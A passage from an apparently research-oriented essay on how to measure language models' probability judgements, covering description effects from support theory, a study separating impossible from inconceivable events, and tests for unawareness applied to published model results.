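So it is reasonable to speak of a capable model's degree of belief, at least about a yes/no question. But all 16 prompts use the same description of the event. A model could have a stable z of 0.20 for "a travel problem" and an equally stable z of 0.28 for "a missed train or another travel problem", and both would predict its decisions well. In support theory, people's degrees of belief also depend on how an event is described.

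The method could still help to separate a change of assessment from a change in the answer. A researcher would fit it to the packed description, then repeat all 16 prompts with the sub-cases named. If the stated number rises by eight points and the model also starts to accept bets it had refused, whatever guides its decisions has changed. If the number rises but the bets stay the same, the wording has affected only how the model writes probabilities. A shift in both wouldn't show whether the model had left out missed trains or given them too little weight, since either would move z.

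### Near zero and inconceivable

An answer near zero is similarly ambiguous. A model might give a cause 1% because it considered the cause and rejected it, treats it as impossible, or cannot make sense of the description. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) studied the last two cases using short phrases that differ only at the end, such as "baking a cake inside a freezer" (impossible) and "baking a cake inside a sigh" (inconceivable).

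People sorted such phrases fairly reliably, calling 83% of the inconceivable ones nonsense and 63% of the impossible ones impossible. But when 50 other people rated how likely the events were on a scale from 0 to 100, impossible events averaged 5.0 and inconceivable ones 4.2, which is not a reliable difference. Both averages were so close to 0 that the scale left little room for a distinction people otherwise make easily.

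Token probabilities did separate the two groups. Hu and colleagues measured the probability that five models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, assigned to each ending. All five gave inconceivable endings lower probabilities than impossible ones on average. A simpler program that predicts words by counting sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the two groups, so word frequency is an unlikely explanation.

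However, these scores measure how well the words fit, not how likely the event is. Hu and colleagues point out that "dragon" is a very likely ending for a sentence about a wizard and something fire-breathing, even though dragons don't exist. Similarly, a low score for "a sigh" shows that the phrase is strange, but it doesn't show that the model treats the event as impossible.

Neither measure detects unawareness. Missed trains are possible and conceivable, and "train" is a natural continuation of "she missed her". Any score for the phrase comes from a prompt that contains it, and that prompt has already brought the case into consideration. To find out whether a model treats a cause as possible, it seems better to ask separately than to infer the answer from a very small number.

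In Karni and Vierø's theory, the final probabilities also don't show whether a person discovered a new outcome or came to accept a link they had thought impossible. French doctors in Panama, for example, stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew of the disease and of the bowls, but saw no link between them. When such a link changes from impossible to possible, it takes probability from the old outcomes by the same proportional rule as a wholly new outcome. The triggers differ, because a person needs evidence to reconsider a possibility they had rejected, while a mention is enough for one that had not come to mind. A question about missed trains should therefore avoid any suggestion that trains were running badly.

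### The tests applied to published results

Unawareness can't explain much of the inconsistency that researchers have found in language models, because the prompt already contained every possibility. The prompt in the GPT-4 study included both kinds of weather, and Li and colleagues defined all three labels before each question. Unawareness also can't explain why Jev gave labels a slightly lower probability when the question named them, because discovering a new case can't cause such a drop.

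Paraphrases work much like impossible cases, since both add an entry to the list without adding a new possibility. In Laya, the small open decision model, paraphrases inflated a wrong answer's share so much that a rise after naming a real sub-case would be very hard to interpret. Jev gave almost nothing extra to paraphrases or unrelated options, so it is a much better subject for a test of unawareness, though its odds among the old options are unstable.

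The mathematics problems whose listed options were all wrong come close to the listing test. When GPT-5-mini solved one of them and then picked a wrong option, its reasoning contained the missing answer. Someone who saw only the final choice might have concluded that the model never produced the correct answer, but the error occurred between the calculation and the choice.

Wolf and colleagues provide the best candidate for a case in which models give too little weight to the groups within a population. Their models often estimated a population better when they answered group by group. The models produced the group estimates themselves, so they were able to consider the groups. Averaging over many answers may explain part of the gain. A direct comparison would ask only for the population estimate, once without the groups and once with the groups and their shares named in the question. Each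 version would yield a single answer, so no averaging would be involved. Naming two irrelevant groups, such as people born on odd and even days, would show how much of any improvement comes from the longer question.
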